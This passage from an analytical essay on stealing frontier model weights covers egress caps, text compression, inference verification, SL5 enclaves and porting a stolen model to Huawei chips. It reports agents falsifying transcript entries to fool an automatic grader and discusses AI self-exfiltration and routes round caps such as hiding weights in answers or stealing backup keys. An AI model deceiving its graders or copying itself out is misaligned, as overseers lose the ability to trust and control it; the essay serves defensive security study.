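The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the agents were in a research environment with some safeguards switched off, and an alert about the weights of its best model might have produced a faster reaction. But all three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, and a state planning a theft could choose when to carry it out.

The incident is also relevant to whether intruders could fool a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if the agents had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the investigators found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Either way, the agents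 were trying to deceive an automatic grader, which is a different task from altering the traffic records of a router that someone else controls.

After the break-in, OpenAI set itself two time limits. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If the paged staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A response that took the full hour would stop a two-hour transfer halfway but would be too slow for the 42-minute version.

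OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That monitoring covers AI models' written reasoning and actions. It might well catch an AI that tries to copy itself out, but a human spy with administrator credentials produces no written reasoning to monitor. Two of OpenAI's other measures are more relevant to the Agent-2 theft. It is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations and checking them for stolen data and unusual volume. It is also working on a system that ends an exercise automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. A firewall that could automatically block the data centre's outgoing traffic in the same way could cut off a transfer before the on-call staff responded.

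## Caps on outgoing data, and copies that a cap does not cover

A cap on outgoing data, also called an egress cap or upload limit, restricts how many bytes can leave in a given time, whoever sends them and for whatever reason. It slows a theft even if no software recognises it, whereas an automatic block depends on that recognition. If an exit can carry 100 GB a day, an intruder with every password in the company still needs 25 days to send out Agent-2's 2.5 TB.

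Caps on outgoing data are the most serious technical objection to a theft within hours. Administrator rights, a stolen key and disabled monitoring give the attackers control of the servers, but they don't speed up a slow outgoing connection.

### How low the cap has to be

With a cap in place, the length of a theft depends on three numbers:

- time = file size ÷ (cap × share of the cap that the thief can use)

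The share matters because the company's ordinary traffic uses the same line. The table shows the result for several caps.

| Cap | Average rate | 2.5 TB | 10 TB | 2.5 TB, thief uses a tenth of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB a day | 116 MB/s | 6 hours | 1 day | 25 days ÷ 10 = 2.5 days |
| 1 TB a day | 11.6 MB/s | 2.5 days | 10 days | 25 days |
| 111 GB a day | 1.3 MB/s | 22.5 days | 90 days | 225 days |
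| 10 GB a day | 0.12 MB/s | 250 days | 2.7 years | 6.8 years |

Any steady cap below 30 TB a day makes the two-hour theft of Agent-2 impossible. But a cap that only slows the theft from two hours to six may not be enough, since OpenAI took more than five hours to act on its alert of 19 July. Making the theft of a 10 TB file take 90 days requires a cap of about 1.3 MB/s (10 Mbit/s), which is slower than many home connections. The exit in the scene is about 78,000 times as fast as that cap.

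The intruder also must not be able to change the cap. An intruder with the firewall administrator's password can raise a cap set in the firewall, but not one set by the physical capacity of the line.

### Greenblatt's proposal

In February 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt says the basic idea was already well known. The post mainly adds an estimate of how low a company could set a cap and still send out the data that its customers and researchers need.

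The estimate compares the text a model writes over its lifetime with the size of its weights:

1. Only the model's answers have to leave the data centre. Users already have their own prompts, which probably make up most of the text that a model processes.
2. Under the Chinchilla rule, a well-known result on how to spend a training budget, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.
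3. If a company expected its best model to write far more text than it was trained on, it would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expects the lifetime output to be at most ten to a hundred times the training text, and perhaps much less.
4. The number of tokens written could then be similar to the number of parameters.

The last step is optimistic. The upper end of the range in step 3 gives 200 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio a cap would have to let through the equivalent of many copies of the model. Greenblatt calls this ratio the main uncertainty and notes that the laboratories have the data to settle it.

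A worked example in the post imagines a GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of eight billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. The books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size, if compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, but 3,200 TB, or 32 times the model's size, if they were stored uncompressed at four bytes per token. The proposal therefore depends heavily on compression. It also depends on models being huge, and the leading models of 2026 seem to be far smaller than 100 TB.

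Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that a cap could fairly cheaply force attackers to break the data centre's physical security, and about 60 per cent that compressing the output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These are one researcher's guesses, though modest ones for someone proposing an idea. He wrote the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and says in it that he is not a security expert.

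The post also suggests ways to reduce how much data has to leave. If a model writes several answers and picks the best, only that one needs to go out. Its private reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on computers in a neighbouring building with its own cap. This last suggestion would suit OpenBrain, which keeps Agent-2 for its own research and has no customers for it.

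Another suggestion is for the company to regularly reshuffle the neurons within layers, so that pieces of the file stolen in different weeks no longer fit together. Reordering them doesn't change what the network calculates, much as reordering the rows in a table doesn't change its total. Thieves could get around this by first saving a complete copy inside the data centre, but they would then have to keep several terabytes hidden there for weeks.

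### What laboratories have done since

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. It described them as the control most specific to protecting model weights, because they use the weights' large file size to the defender's advantage. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, Anthropic's systems can block the traffic. The company expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems".

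The word "preliminary" and the talk of future limits imply that the caps of 2025 were not yet that low. Anthropic gave no figure, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Like the other ASL-3 measures, the caps were not aimed mainly at thieves who work for a state. Anthropic reported that to set the limits, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

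OpenAI's measures after the Hugging Face break-in serve a similar purpose. They are a short list of approved destinations for outgoing data and checks for unusual volume. But an intruder might evade the checks or misuse an approved destination, and neither measure sets a fixed limit on the total amount of data that can leave.

### How much text has to get out

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap on outgoing data just high enough for that text would then let a thief take the whole model in about a day, or Agent-2 in two and a half days.

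The estimate of 1 TB a day contains an arithmetic error. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes a token that is 2 TB, but Rinberg gives 500 GB. Rinberg then assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. Starting from 2 TB, the result is 4 TB a day. Rinberg adds that the output share is probably below half, and at 10 per cent the total would be 0.8 TB, close to the original estimate.

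A reader of the post worked instead from Google's figure of about a quadrillion tokens processed a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, Google was sending out about 7 TB of text a day, or 700 GB from each of ten data centres. Allowing for growth since then, the reader estimated that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB a day and that a model takes up 1 to 10 TB. Rinberg largely agreed. At the output rate estimated for July 2025, Google's models together would take eight months to produce the 800 trillion tokens in Greenblatt's imaginary library.

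These estimates are rough, but they all imply that a service sending uncompressed text needs enough outgoing capacity for a thief to take the model in between a few hours and ten days. Splitting the service between sites helps if each site has its own cap. If a total cap of 1 TB a day is divided evenly among ten sites, an intruder at one site would need 25 days to take Agent-2's 2.5 TB, but an intruder at all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in two and a half days.

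### Whether customers would notice

These times assume that the thief uses the whole cap. Another reader objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. In this reader's view, the thief can use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods, plus whatever customer traffic they can replace before somebody reacts.

Rinberg agreed that a thief was unlikely to replace all the traffic, but said the estimates are easy to scale. If only 10 per cent of the traffic is available, the theft takes ten times as long. Rinberg defended the simple calculation as a worst case that holds even if the thief fools every monitor. A cap is also easy to check, since it takes fewer than 200 lines of code or is "literally just the width of a wire".

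The objection makes caps look more effective than they do in the worst case. A thief could take Agent-2 through a 1 TB cap in two and a half days only by cutting off every customer for the whole time. A thief who wanted to go unnoticed might manage a tenth of the traffic, and the theft would then take 25 days.

Traffic varies over the day, so a cap equal to the average would slow the service at busy times, but a higher cap would leave spare capacity that a thief could use. Rinberg proposes a token bucket, a standard method in which permission to send builds up at a steady rate, to a fixed maximum, and every byte sent uses some of it. The service can then exceed its average for a while but not for a whole day. The maximum has to be much smaller than the weights, because otherwise a thief could wait for a quiet night and send the whole file in one burst.

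### Compressing the answers

Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company can shrink its answers before they leave and set a lower cap. Language models are very good at this. Suppose that the same small model runs on both sides of the capped line and predicts each next token. A method called arithmetic coding then needs the following number of bits for a token to which the small model gave probability p:

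- bits = log₂(1 ÷ p)

A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The receiving side makes the same predictions, so it can rebuild the text exactly. Thieves could steal the small model from the outer side, so it has to be one whose loss the company can accept, such as an open model.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several versions in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The last column of the table below applies their results to a service that produces 1 TB of text a day, measured before compression, and caps its outgoing data at 1 TB a day.

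| Method | Compressed size | Tested on | Time to steal 2.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 2.5 days |
| Small open model | 18% | Chatbot conversations | 14 days |
| The same, adapted to the topic | 9% | Chatbot conversations | 28 days |
| Shorter rewrite, then compression | 4% | Competition mathematics | 64 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | Mathematics, science and code | At least 625 days, if it always worked |

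The methods in the second and third rows reproduce the text exactly. For the adapted version, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of ten topics, such as code or fiction. Software chose the add-on from the user's prompt alone and often picked the wrong one, but even a wrong add-on helped, so the compressed size still averaged 10 per cent.

At 9 per cent, a token takes about 1.5 bits, about 15 times the tenth of a bit in Greenblatt's GPT-6 example. An experiment in the appendix to Greenblatt's post got below one bit per token by training the small model to imitate the large one. The experiment used old, small models that always chose the most likely next word, and Greenblatt doubted that this method alone would reach a tenth of a bit.

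For the fourth row, the large model rewrote its answer as briefly as it could. The new version was about a quarter as long but harder to predict, because rewriting had removed the stock phrases that compress best. The overall saving was therefore about twofold.

The last method works like the game of Twenty Questions. Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models in the test, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus, the largest, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the protected side, because that side can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions.

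This is far from ready for use. With ten answers from Opus, Haiku fixed between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus could solve, depending on the test. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have with a real customer. On the easier tests, Opus's answers often added little. In a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku fixed 23 per cent of its mistakes with Opus's answers and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions.

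A company could use the first two methods today, but it would have to run an extra model on both sides of the line. They make the cap about ten times tighter, so stealing the weights would take weeks instead of days. All the results are for text. Pictures, sound and video are much larger and normally leave a service already compressed, so a company that generates them at the same site would need a much higher cap.

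### Checking that the answers came from the model

A low cap and a short list of approved destinations prevent a thief from just opening a connection to a relay. One remaining route is to hide pieces of the weights in the answers customers receive, for instance by encoding them in the choice between two equally good words. An accomplice who is a customer then collects the answers and reassembles the weights.

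In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed a method called inference verification to detect this. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. The computer generates the random numbers for the draw from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the draw and should get the same answer.

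The check works like this:

1. The system logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the answers at random.
3. It runs the model once over each complete answer and works out which token the model should have drawn at each position.
4. It flags tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to draw with that seed.

Reading a finished answer uses the chips several times more efficiently than writing one, and the server needs to check only a small share of the traffic. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

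An uncompromised server doesn't always reproduce its own answers, because rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with the number of requests being processed. In the researchers' tests, this made more than one next token acceptable at only about 2 per cent of positions. A thief who wants to pass the check can hide data only at those positions.

With the largest model tested, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity available for hidden data, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take over 200 days instead of one, and stealing Agent-2 would take about 500 days.

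This slowdown doesn't multiply with the gain from compression, because verification limits how much a thief can hide in the choice of words, and compressing the text afterwards doesn't change those words. Compression allows a lower cap on all outgoing data, while verification makes the part of the cap that customers' answers use almost useless to a thief.

The evidence comes from four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and answers of up to 500 tokens. Agent-2 would be more than 150 times larger than the biggest of them. The method also performed slightly worse with longer prompts. The paper gives two figures for the false-alarm rate, below 1 per cent of tokens and 0.01 per cent. The first could mean up to five false alarms in a 500-token answer. The second means one in every twenty such answers, which an operator could tolerate much more easily.

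The scheme also works only if nobody has tampered with the checking server or the logs, and if the thief cannot choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. An insider might be able to break these conditions. If the same rogue administrator runs both the inference servers and the checking server, the check is useless. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a separate team could run the checking server, which would be largely cut off from the rest of the network.

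Someone who co-wrote both this study and the compression study works at Anthropic. This suggests that the company takes these ideas seriously, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic uses either method.

### Hardware limits in the draft SL5 standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires all systems that work directly with the weights, whether for training, answering requests or research on the model's internals, to be inside a Weight Enclave. This is an isolated zone within a single building, on a network with no connection to the internet. As the last line of defence, hardware caps how fast data can leave the zone, so that the weights stay safe even if every other protection fails and nobody notices.

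The draft standard tells each company to set its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and doesn't give a number. It says a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that companies otherwise need other controls. To keep the output small, it recommends removing the model's reasoning and combining results before they cross the boundary.

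Data too large to send under the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. This would be a drastic change for companies that train one model at several sites. At 1.3 MB/s, one of the 22 GB updates in Fireworks AI's sample run would take almost five hours to send, and a full 1.1 TB copy almost ten days. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may prove infeasible under their rules. They mention a speculative alternative in which sites synchronise once a day by exchanging drives.

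The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance network link could be made safe against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If one could, companies might be able to keep some fast links between their own sites.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya estimates that devices that monitor all traffic between a data centre and the outside would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Because monitoring outgoing traffic is so cheap, the main drawback of a cap is the work that researchers can no longer do over a fast connection.

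No laboratory could adopt the whole standard quickly. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. The draft focuses on buildings and chips because companies have to plan for them years in advance.

### How AI 2027 uses a cap

The AI Futures Project knew about this objection, and its scenario explains why OpenBrain has no cap when the theft happens. The company trains across several sites that have to exchange weights, so it leaves its fast connections open. After losing Agent-2, it closes many of them to protect Agent-3, whose weights take up about 10 TB "at full precision". This slows the company's progress only slightly, and a similar theft would then take over three months.

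The reason is believable, because companies trained across several sites in 2026 and sent weights between them. But fast links between a company's own buildings don't require an equally fast connection to the internet. OpenBrain could have capped outgoing internet traffic at every site and kept the internal links fast. A thief could then move the weights between buildings at full speed, but could only send them out slowly from any of them. One site without the cap would be enough for a fast theft, though, and perhaps the scenario is meant to describe that case.

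The scenario also seems to underestimate how much the later fix would disrupt training. If the cap were low enough that sending 10 TB took three months, OpenBrain's sites could exchange only about five 22 GB updates a day over the capped connections. The company would have to reorganise its training or keep some fast private links outside the cap.

The three-month estimate also applies only to the full-precision file, which is 10 TB. At 1.3 MB/s, each terabyte takes nine days to transfer. If "full precision" means 16 bits per parameter, a 4-bit copy from the inference servers is 2.5 TB and takes 22.5 days. If it means 8 bits, the 4-bit copy is 5 TB and takes 45 days. A company that wants three months of protection should base its cap on the smallest usable copy of the model.

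The table in the forecast behind the scenario does not consistently follow Dean's definition of weight security. That definition gives the attacker two months, so the required monthly rate should be half the model's size. The rates for three of the table's six dates fit this definition, and whether a fourth does depends on the version of the table.

| Date | Model size | Monthly rate in the forecast | Time this implies | Monthly rate for two months |
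|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 TB or 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 2 or 4 months | 0.5 or 1 TB |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB | 4 months | 2 TB |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB | 3.2 months | 4 TB |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2 months | 5 TB |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB | 2 months | 4 TB |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB | 2 months | 2.5 TB |

The mismatches hardly affect the Agent-2 theft, because moving 2.5 TB in two hours corresponds to 900 TB a month, at least 180 times any rate in the table. If OpenBrain could reliably stop an attacker who takes two months to send out a 10 TB model, at less than 2 MB/s, it could easily stop one sending data about 180 times as fast.

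A cap works the same way against an AI that tries to copy itself out. The 50 TB model in Gwern's story would take about 15 months to transfer under a 1.3 MB/s cap.

### Greenblatt's later doubts

Greenblatt commented on *AI 2027* before its publication and has since become less optimistic about upload limits, partly because of a trend towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning. A smaller file takes less time to upload under the same cap. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so companies tend to generate more text with them. Both changes weaken the 2024 argument. Dean's forecast already includes the smaller file sizes.

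The other reason is that thieves may be able to compress the model further than Greenblatt had thought, for example by distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The second model can be much smaller, and it can be one the thief already owns. Greenblatt is particularly concerned about the skills that a model acquires through reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thinks the security forecast overlooks the possibility that a thief might transfer these skills to another model without copying the original weights.

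In 2024 Greenblatt considered distillation, which means training an imitation on the original model's answers, inside the victim's data centre. He thought it would be very hard to hide, because it occupies many chips for a long time. A thief can also collect answers as a customer and train the imitation elsewhere. A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because the answers are what the company sells. But the imitation would normally be worse than the original. OpenBrain also doesn't sell access to Agent-2, so distillation is a bigger threat to a company with a public service than to OpenBrain in this scene.

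An intruder who controls the servers could also run the model there, without the company's monitoring, so that only its answers would have to leave. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than stealing the weights but could still cause huge problems. He guesses that a company could make it hard for an intruder to do this without eventually being detected.

### Drives carried out by hand

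A network cap doesn't limit what people carry out of the building. A pocket-sized solid-state drive that writes 3 GB/s can store a 2.5 TB file in about 14 minutes. The theft could again take less than two hours.

Stealing the weights on a drive would be a different operation from the theft in *AI 2027*, however, where the attackers work over the network and can be anywhere in the world. Somebody would have to stand next to the right machine and have a readable copy of the weights, or an accomplice who can provide one. In many companies, the technicians who enter the data centre are not the engineers who administer the software. The spy also risks arrest at the door. The CIA probably lost its hacking tools this way in 2016, but it had no effective controls on removable drives.

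Greenblatt counts it as a big success if a cap forces thieves to take this route. His post describes a building with one entrance and thick concrete walls. Guards search and scan everyone who leaves, staff work in groups of five who watch each other, and equipment never comes out. He says attackers might still drill through a wall or hide a small robot in the building during construction.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has similar rules. Entering the most sensitive areas without an escort requires the highest of five internal clearances, and even then a second cleared person must be present. The draft also forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones. But under the same rules, large transfers between sites go on encrypted drives, so drives full of weights would regularly and legitimately leave the building. A thief who took one would also need the key, which the company can send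 separately or keep in protected hardware at the destination.

### Copies in other places

A cap protects only the building that has it, but a company usually keeps copies of its weights in several places. Rinberg and colleagues list some systems that their method doesn't cover.

Backups, for example, are normally encrypted, and a company may store them at a site with a much faster outgoing connection than its inference servers have. Intruders who copy the encrypted backup from there then need only the key from the protected site. A typical key is 32 bytes, too small for any practical cap to stop. A cap therefore protects the weights only if the backups and keys are protected too, ideally with hardware that never releases a key in readable form.

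The machines that staff use for development can also hold copies that a cap does not cover. Researchers load weights to fine-tune a model or study it, and their programs may save intermediate copies in storage that many colleagues can read. An employee with valid credentials might also be able to upload a file from there to outside cloud storage. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading laboratory worked with weights in late 2024, which gives a rough idea of how many such machines there could be. The draft SL5 standard would move all this work into the enclaves, where only approved and signed programs can run.

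Copies of the weights held at other companies are the hardest to protect. Leading laboratories rent much of their computing power and also sell their models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud company then owns the building and its outgoing network connection, and its employees maintain the machines. Large clouds have experienced security teams, but each site also serves other customers who need fast connections, so a cap on outgoing data has to apply only to the laboratory's machines.

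Smaller providers may have fewer people to set up and watch such a system. Copies can also spread widely during training. Fireworks AI ran Cursor's model on clusters in the United States and Europe, and each cluster needs a complete copy of the weights to start from. If a laboratory's model runs at ten sites and only nine have a cap that would delay a thief for 90 days, a well-informed thief will target the site without one.

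## How long the thief would need to run the stolen model

When the last fragment arrives in China, DeepCent has a 2.5 TB file but no working copy of Agent-2. *AI 2027* says little about what happens next, except that the company "scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently". The scramble has three milestones:

- a first correct answer, which shows that the file is intact and the software calculates properly
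- efficient serving, in which each chip produces nearly as much text as it would for a skilled operator
- enough copies to matter, meaning thousands of AI researchers working at once and the computing power for their experiments

Good engineers can shorten the time needed to get a first answer from the stolen model and to run it efficiently, but the number of copies that can run also depends on how many chips the thief has.

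### From fragments to a first answer

The thieves first decrypt the 25 fragments and put them in order. At 1 GB/s this takes 42 minutes, and several machines working in parallel could do it in a few minutes.

The order of the stolen numbers may not be obvious, because a running server spreads a model over many chips and often rearranges the numbers so that the chips can read them faster. The thieves' engineers have to work out which numbers belong to which layer and expert. OpenBrain also updates Agent-2 every day, so a theft that coincides with an update could mix two versions. That would probably do little harm, because successive versions differ only slightly. In Fireworks AI's sample run, the changes between versions took up about 2 per cent as much space as the full model.

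The engineers then need the configuration, the tokenizer and the inference code. If they have stolen all three and own the same Nvidia chips as OpenBrain, most of the code should run unchanged. They would still have to remove its connections to OpenBrain's internal services, such as those that check logins and distribute requests.

A thief with only the weights and the configuration would have to write the inference code. Open-source software already contains most of the usual building blocks, so this might take days for a model that resembles published ones. A secret new component could take much longer, because a small misunderstanding of how it works can make the model perform worse while it still runs.

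A fluent first answer doesn't prove that the model works properly. Engineers who move a published model to new chips can compare its test scores with the developer's. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1’s Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* describes such a check for DeepSeek's R1 on a chip from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The target was to come within one question of DeepSeek's score on a mathematics competition and within half a percentage point on a set of 500 problems. OpenBrain has not published Agent-2's scores, so DeepCent could do this only if its spies had obtained some.

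DeepCent would have suitable Nvidia hardware. The AI Futures Project expects China to smuggle in about 60,000 GB300 chips, the type OpenBrain's servers use, by mid-2026. DeepCent could then get a first answer from the stolen model within hours or days, before anyone has adapted the model to Chinese chips.

### How many chips one copy needs

The minimum number of chips depends on the memory of each:

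- chips needed for the weights = file size ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Ascend chips. It shows how many chips are needed for a 2.5 TB file and for the 10 TB that five trillion parameters take up at 16 bits.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Chips for 2.5 TB | Chips for 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 20 | 79 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 20 | 79 |
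| Ascend 950DT, full version | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 18 | 70 |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 27 | 105 |
| Nvidia chip in a GB300 rack | About 278 GB | 8 TB/s | 9 | 36 |

Twenty chips with 128 GB each have 2.56 TB of memory, which leaves only 60 GB for everything except the weights. After the weights, the key-value cache takes up the most memory. It stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them, and it grows with the number and length of conversations.

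How fast a conversation's memory use grows depends on the model's design. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 70 KB per token, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 516 KB. AI agents that read large amounts of code have very long conversations. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the average request to DeepSeek's own service contained about 98,000 tokens, according to figures DeepSeek released. At that length, one conversation takes up about 7 GB with V3's design and 51 GB with Llama's.

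The 20-chip minimum therefore has room for at most eight such conversations on V3's design, or one on Llama's. With 32 chips, about 1.6 TB would be free, enough for more than 200 conversations on V3's design or about 30 on Llama's. In practice, the software also needs some of this memory.

This is not much hardware for a large laboratory. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips. If each chip has 128 GB of memory, the system has 49 TB in total, enough to hold nearly five copies of the 16-bit version of Agent-2.

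### Why the file may need conversion

Two common 4-bit formats differ in the scaling factors they store with each block of numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 stores a fairly precise factor for every 16 numbers. MXFP4, a rival industry standard, stores one for every 32, and the factor has to be a power of two. A chip designed for MXFP4 can't calculate directly with an NVFP4 file.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, can calculate at 4 bits, but Huawei has announced support for the industry standard and not for Nvidia's format. The older 910C has no 4-bit arithmetic for this purpose at all. If OpenBrain stored Agent-2 in NVFP4, DeepCent would have three options on Huawei's chips:

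- Expand the weights to 16 bits. This loses practically no accuracy but makes the file four times as large, so one copy needs 79 chips with 128 GB instead of 20.
- Keep the weights at 4 bits in memory and expand each piece just before using it. This saves memory but needs special software and extra calculation.
- Convert the weights to a compact format that the chip supports. The file stays small, but rounding changes many of the numbers slightly, and engineers have to test whether the model has got worse.

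Conversion is a routine step for open models. Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend* includes conversion in its instructions for moving a model from graphics chips to Huawei's chips. A program can convert the whole file in hours, and most of the remaining work is checking the results.

The inference code is harder to move than the model weights. OpenBrain would have written it for Nvidia's CUDA, which doesn't work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei's equivalent, CANN, far less mature. An earlier Epoch AI article describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". DeepCent's engineers would have to replace or rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each type of calculation on the chip.

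### From a working model to an efficient one

The easiest way to split a model over 20 chips is by layer, so that each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. With a single user, only one chip works at a time. Suppose Agent-2, like Kimi K3, uses about 4 per cent of its parameters, or 200 billion, for each token. At 4 bits each, these take up 100 GB, and 910C chips that each read 3.2 TB/s need 31 milliseconds to read them in turn. The model can then write at most about 32 tokens a second. That is fast enough to test it, but using 20 chips for one conversation is very wasteful.

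Serving many conversations together is far more efficient, because a chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them. A mixture-of-experts model needs more conversations to get this benefit, because each token uses only some of the weights. If Agent-2 used 16 of 896 experts per token, as Kimi K3 does, 56 conversations would give each expert an average of one token at a time. Giving each expert 64 tokens would take 3,584 conversations. At 98,000 tokens each, their caches would take up about 25 TB even with V3's compact design, which would fill the memory of nearly 200 chips with 128 GB each. Efficient serving would therefore take hundreds of chips, although about 20 are enough for a first answer.

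Operators usually spread the experts over many chips, which have to exchange small messages constantly. According to Epoch AI, this suits Huawei's approach of joining many weaker chips into one large system. But Huawei's newest systems, with up to 8,192 chips, can't connect every chip to every other at full speed, so good software has to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips.

Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change the speed of the same hardware by more than a factor of ten. A laboratory with poor software could get only as much output from 100,000 chips as one with good software gets from 10,000.

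DeepSeek's service shows how much tuning is involved. On Huawei's Ascend 950, its V4.1 Flash model began to answer after a median of 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens a second in each conversation. To achieve this, DeepSeek optimised the kernels, communication between chips, memory use and task scheduling. The service also prepares the next batch while the chips are still working on the previous one.

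The fast start depends heavily on reusing earlier results. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper on science and technology, reports that 97.2 per cent of input tokens were already in the cache. The chips had to process fewer than 3,000 of the about 98,000 tokens in an average request from scratch. Zhong Xinlong, an AI researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, told the newspaper that finishing a port to Chinese chips has often shown only that the model runs. He considers speed, capacity and reliability under heavy use the real test, and thinks that simply moving the code across makes poor use of the chip.

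### How quickly companies have done it

Outside companies can start serving a large open model within days. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The Star's *Tech war* (2025) reported on 5 February that Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu had worked through the Lunar New Year holiday to offer DeepSeek's new models on their clouds. Huawei's developer site for Ascend had the models by 4 February, 15 days after R1's release. But R1 has the same architecture as V3, which DeepSeek had released on 26 December, so engineers had had 40 days to study that architecture by 4 February.

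Later models worked on Ascend from the first day. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, came with optimisations for Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the V4 family was released on 24 April 2026, with support for two generations of Huawei systems the same day. Within hours, Huawei said in a livestream that its whole range of large Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to V4 (South China Morning Post).

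These same-day launches don't mean the work took a day. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, says Huawei had worked closely with DeepSeek to get V4 running on all of Huawei's Ascend products. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had already checked, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, V4's method of spreading experts across chips. Neither company has said when this work began.

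Full efficiency came later. On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software behind its own service, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). At the start of December, just over seven months after V4's launch, it released the optimised code it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips and said they were already handling substantial traffic. The tuning took at most those seven months, since DeepSeek may have used the system for some time before announcing it.

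The Chinese state newspaper Global Times says in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) that Ascend users had long had to spend substantial time on such adaptation, because most inference software was tuned for CUDA. DeepSeek's code now gives them a much better starting point. But Zhong says DeepSeek has not released all of its system. The missing parts include the cache shared by many machines and the software that balances work between copies of the model.

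A thief has a harder job than these companies did. The companies had DeepSeek's technical reports, its reference code and test scores to compare with their own. Huawei also had DeepSeek's cooperation before launch, and DeepSeek could design V4 with Huawei's chips in mind. OpenBrain designs Agent-2 for its own hardware, and DeepCent's engineers can't ask OpenBrain what an undocumented setting means or learn from faults reported by thousands of outside users.

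The leak of Meta's Llama in March 2023 is weaker evidence that a stolen model is easy to run than people often claim. Hobbyists had the smallest version working on a laptop within about a week, but Meta had published the inference code, and even the largest version had 65 billion parameters, about 1/77 as many as Agent-2.

These cases suggest roughly the following times for a well-prepared national laboratory that has also stolen the code. They are estimates, since nobody has publicly documented the theft and reuse of a model this large.

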